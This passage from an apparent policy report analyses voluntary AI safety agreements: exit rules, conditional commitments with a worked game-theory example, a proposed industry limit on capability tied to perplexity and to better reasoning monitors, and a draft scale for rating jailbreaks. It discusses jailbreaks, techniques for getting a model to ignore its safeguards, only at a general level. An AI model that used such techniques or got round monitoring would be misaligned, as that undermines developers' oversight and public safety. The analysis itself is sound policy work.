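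A shared standard could make leaving harder in ways that a company's own policy can't. An outside body could decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Members could agree to keep following the rules for a year after giving notice, which would stop a developer from leaving on the day its model failed a test. They could also require some work in advance, such as building and testing a secure environment before training a model likely to need it. Each of these makes signing early more burdensome and would probably lose a few members, but the remaining promises would be worth more.

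### Promises that depend on other developers

Developers often say they can't adopt a safeguard unless their rivals do too. Google DeepMind, for example, writes that its framework would reduce risk for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". A conditional commitment addresses this objection by letting a developer promise to adopt a safeguard only if enough others make the same promise.

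In a simple example, five developers consider a rule that brings each member 6 points, perhaps through customer trust and a lower risk of accidents. A developer that follows the rule also loses 10 points if its rivals are free to take its customers, but only 4 if all five are bound. Signing an ordinary promise alone therefore leaves a developer 4 points worse off overall, so nobody wants to go first, even though each would gain 2 if all five followed the rule.

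Now suppose each of the five developers signs a promise that takes effect only when all five have signed. A developer that signs loses nothing if a rival refuses, and gains 2 points if they all sign. A rule that no developer would adopt alone can therefore win unanimous support without being weakened.

The weakness is that any one developer can stop the whole agreement. One of the five might doubt the danger, see a rival's restraint as an opportunity, or demand a concession in return for signing. The standard would then protect nobody, even if the other four were willing to sign.

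To remove this veto, the organisers could let the rule take effect after four signatures. Suppose each of the four members then loses 5 points, because some of its customers move to the outsider, but still comes out 1 point ahead. The outsider gains 3 points by taking those customers, which is more than the 2 it would get by joining, so any developer would rather be the outsider than join. If two developers wait for the rest to sign, only three sign and the rule never takes effect.

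Treaties that need a minimum number of ratifications have the same problem. Gilligan notes that countries may hold back in the hope of benefiting from a treaty without joining, and regret it when too many others do the same. His model avoids this by requiring everyone's agreement, as the five-signature rule does.

A small penalty for staying out would solve the problem in the example. If the outsider lost a few contracts worth more than 1 point in total, joining would be the better choice. For safeguards against model theft, however, a rule may be nearly useless if even one developer with a capable model and poor security stays out. The organisers could insist on particular developers' signatures, but this would give each of those developers a veto.

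They must also decide what happens when a developer leaves. If all five developers are bound and any departure releases the rest, a developer that leaves loses its 2-point gain, so it has good reason to stay. Under the four-signature rule, the others would remain bound, so the first developer to leave would raise its gain from 2 to 3. A new competitor could undermine either arrangement, because both assume that the market has only five developers. A good conditional commitment would therefore need regular updates to its list of relevant developers.

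None of the six AI agreements signed or published between 2023 and 2026 makes its duties depend on a set number of signatures. Testing such a condition with an inexpensive safeguard would show whether developers who blame their rivals for holding them back will act once that obstacle is gone.

### A common limit on development

Under a limit on development, leading developers would all stop at an agreed level of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed this on 22 November 2026 in an essay called "Perplexity and Intelligence". He wants an industry standard that sets an initial limit and lists what developers must achieve before they exceed it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. In September he had written that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed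 for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety requirements existed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

Pachocki's main measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) gives some of his figures, which are logarithms of perplexity. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored 0.91. Powerful abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and he expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability of about 37 per cent, and a model at 0.69 would give it about 50 per cent.

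Pachocki prefers perplexity because tests of particular tasks quickly become too easy. Such a limit could attract members because it does not yet restrict developers that are still far from it, and those close to it would all have to stop at the same level. It is also easier to accept than an open-ended pause because it includes a condition for going further. As an example of such a condition, Pachocki suggests a successor to the systems that currently monitor a model's step-by-step reasoning.

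*OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports that the chief scientist did not say what the initial limit should be or when it should start. Without a number, a developer can't tell whether the proposal would affect it next month or in five years. Sam Altman supported the idea immediately, but by the following day Infobae had found no signed agreement or public response from other developers.

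Pachocki acknowledges several problems with using perplexity as the measure. Developers train and test their models on different text, so two equally capable models might score 0.72 and 0.76. If the limit were 0.74, only one would have to stop. Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any particular useful task. And a model can become more capable by reasoning for longer without its perplexity changing, so a developer could respect the limit and still build something much more dangerous. This may be why he would combine perplexity with other measurements.

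The leading developers would also lose most of their lead under a shared limit, because they would reach it first and wait while others caught up. A developer that refused to join could pass them all. If a single careless developer beyond the limit could cause a catastrophe, every serious competitor would have to join, and members would again have to choose between letting any one company veto the agreement and letting some companies free ride. A joint halt is also among the agreements most vulnerable to challenge under competition law.

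Someone must also judge whether monitoring has improved enough to resume. Developers waiting at the limit would have a strong financial interest in saying that it has. If they also chose the test, the limit might delay them only until they agreed on an easy one.

### A common scale without duties

Developers can also agree on how to measure a problem before they agree on what to do about it. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a draft scale for rating "jailbreaks", techniques for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares the scale to the standard system for rating flaws in ordinary software. The ratings depend on how much a jailbreak helps an attacker and how easily people could find and use it. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before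 then.

A rating scale is very easy to accept because it doesn't require a developer to fix anything. Security teams at different companies could still use it to describe flaws in the same terms and decide which need attention first. If developers later agreed to fix the most serious jailbreaks within a certain number of days, they would already have a definition of "most serious".

The scale, though, protects people only if it changes what developers do. A company could rate every jailbreak accurately and leave them all open. The draft also measures a jailbreak against what attackers can already do with other models and tools, a baseline that will shift as models improve. This helps security teams set priorities, but if one careless developer released a powerful model without safeguards, similar jailbreaks elsewhere would receive lower ratings even though the danger to the public had grown.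 A standard that attached duties to the ratings would need a fixed baseline as well as the shifting one, or its requirements could weaken as the least careful developer's models improved.
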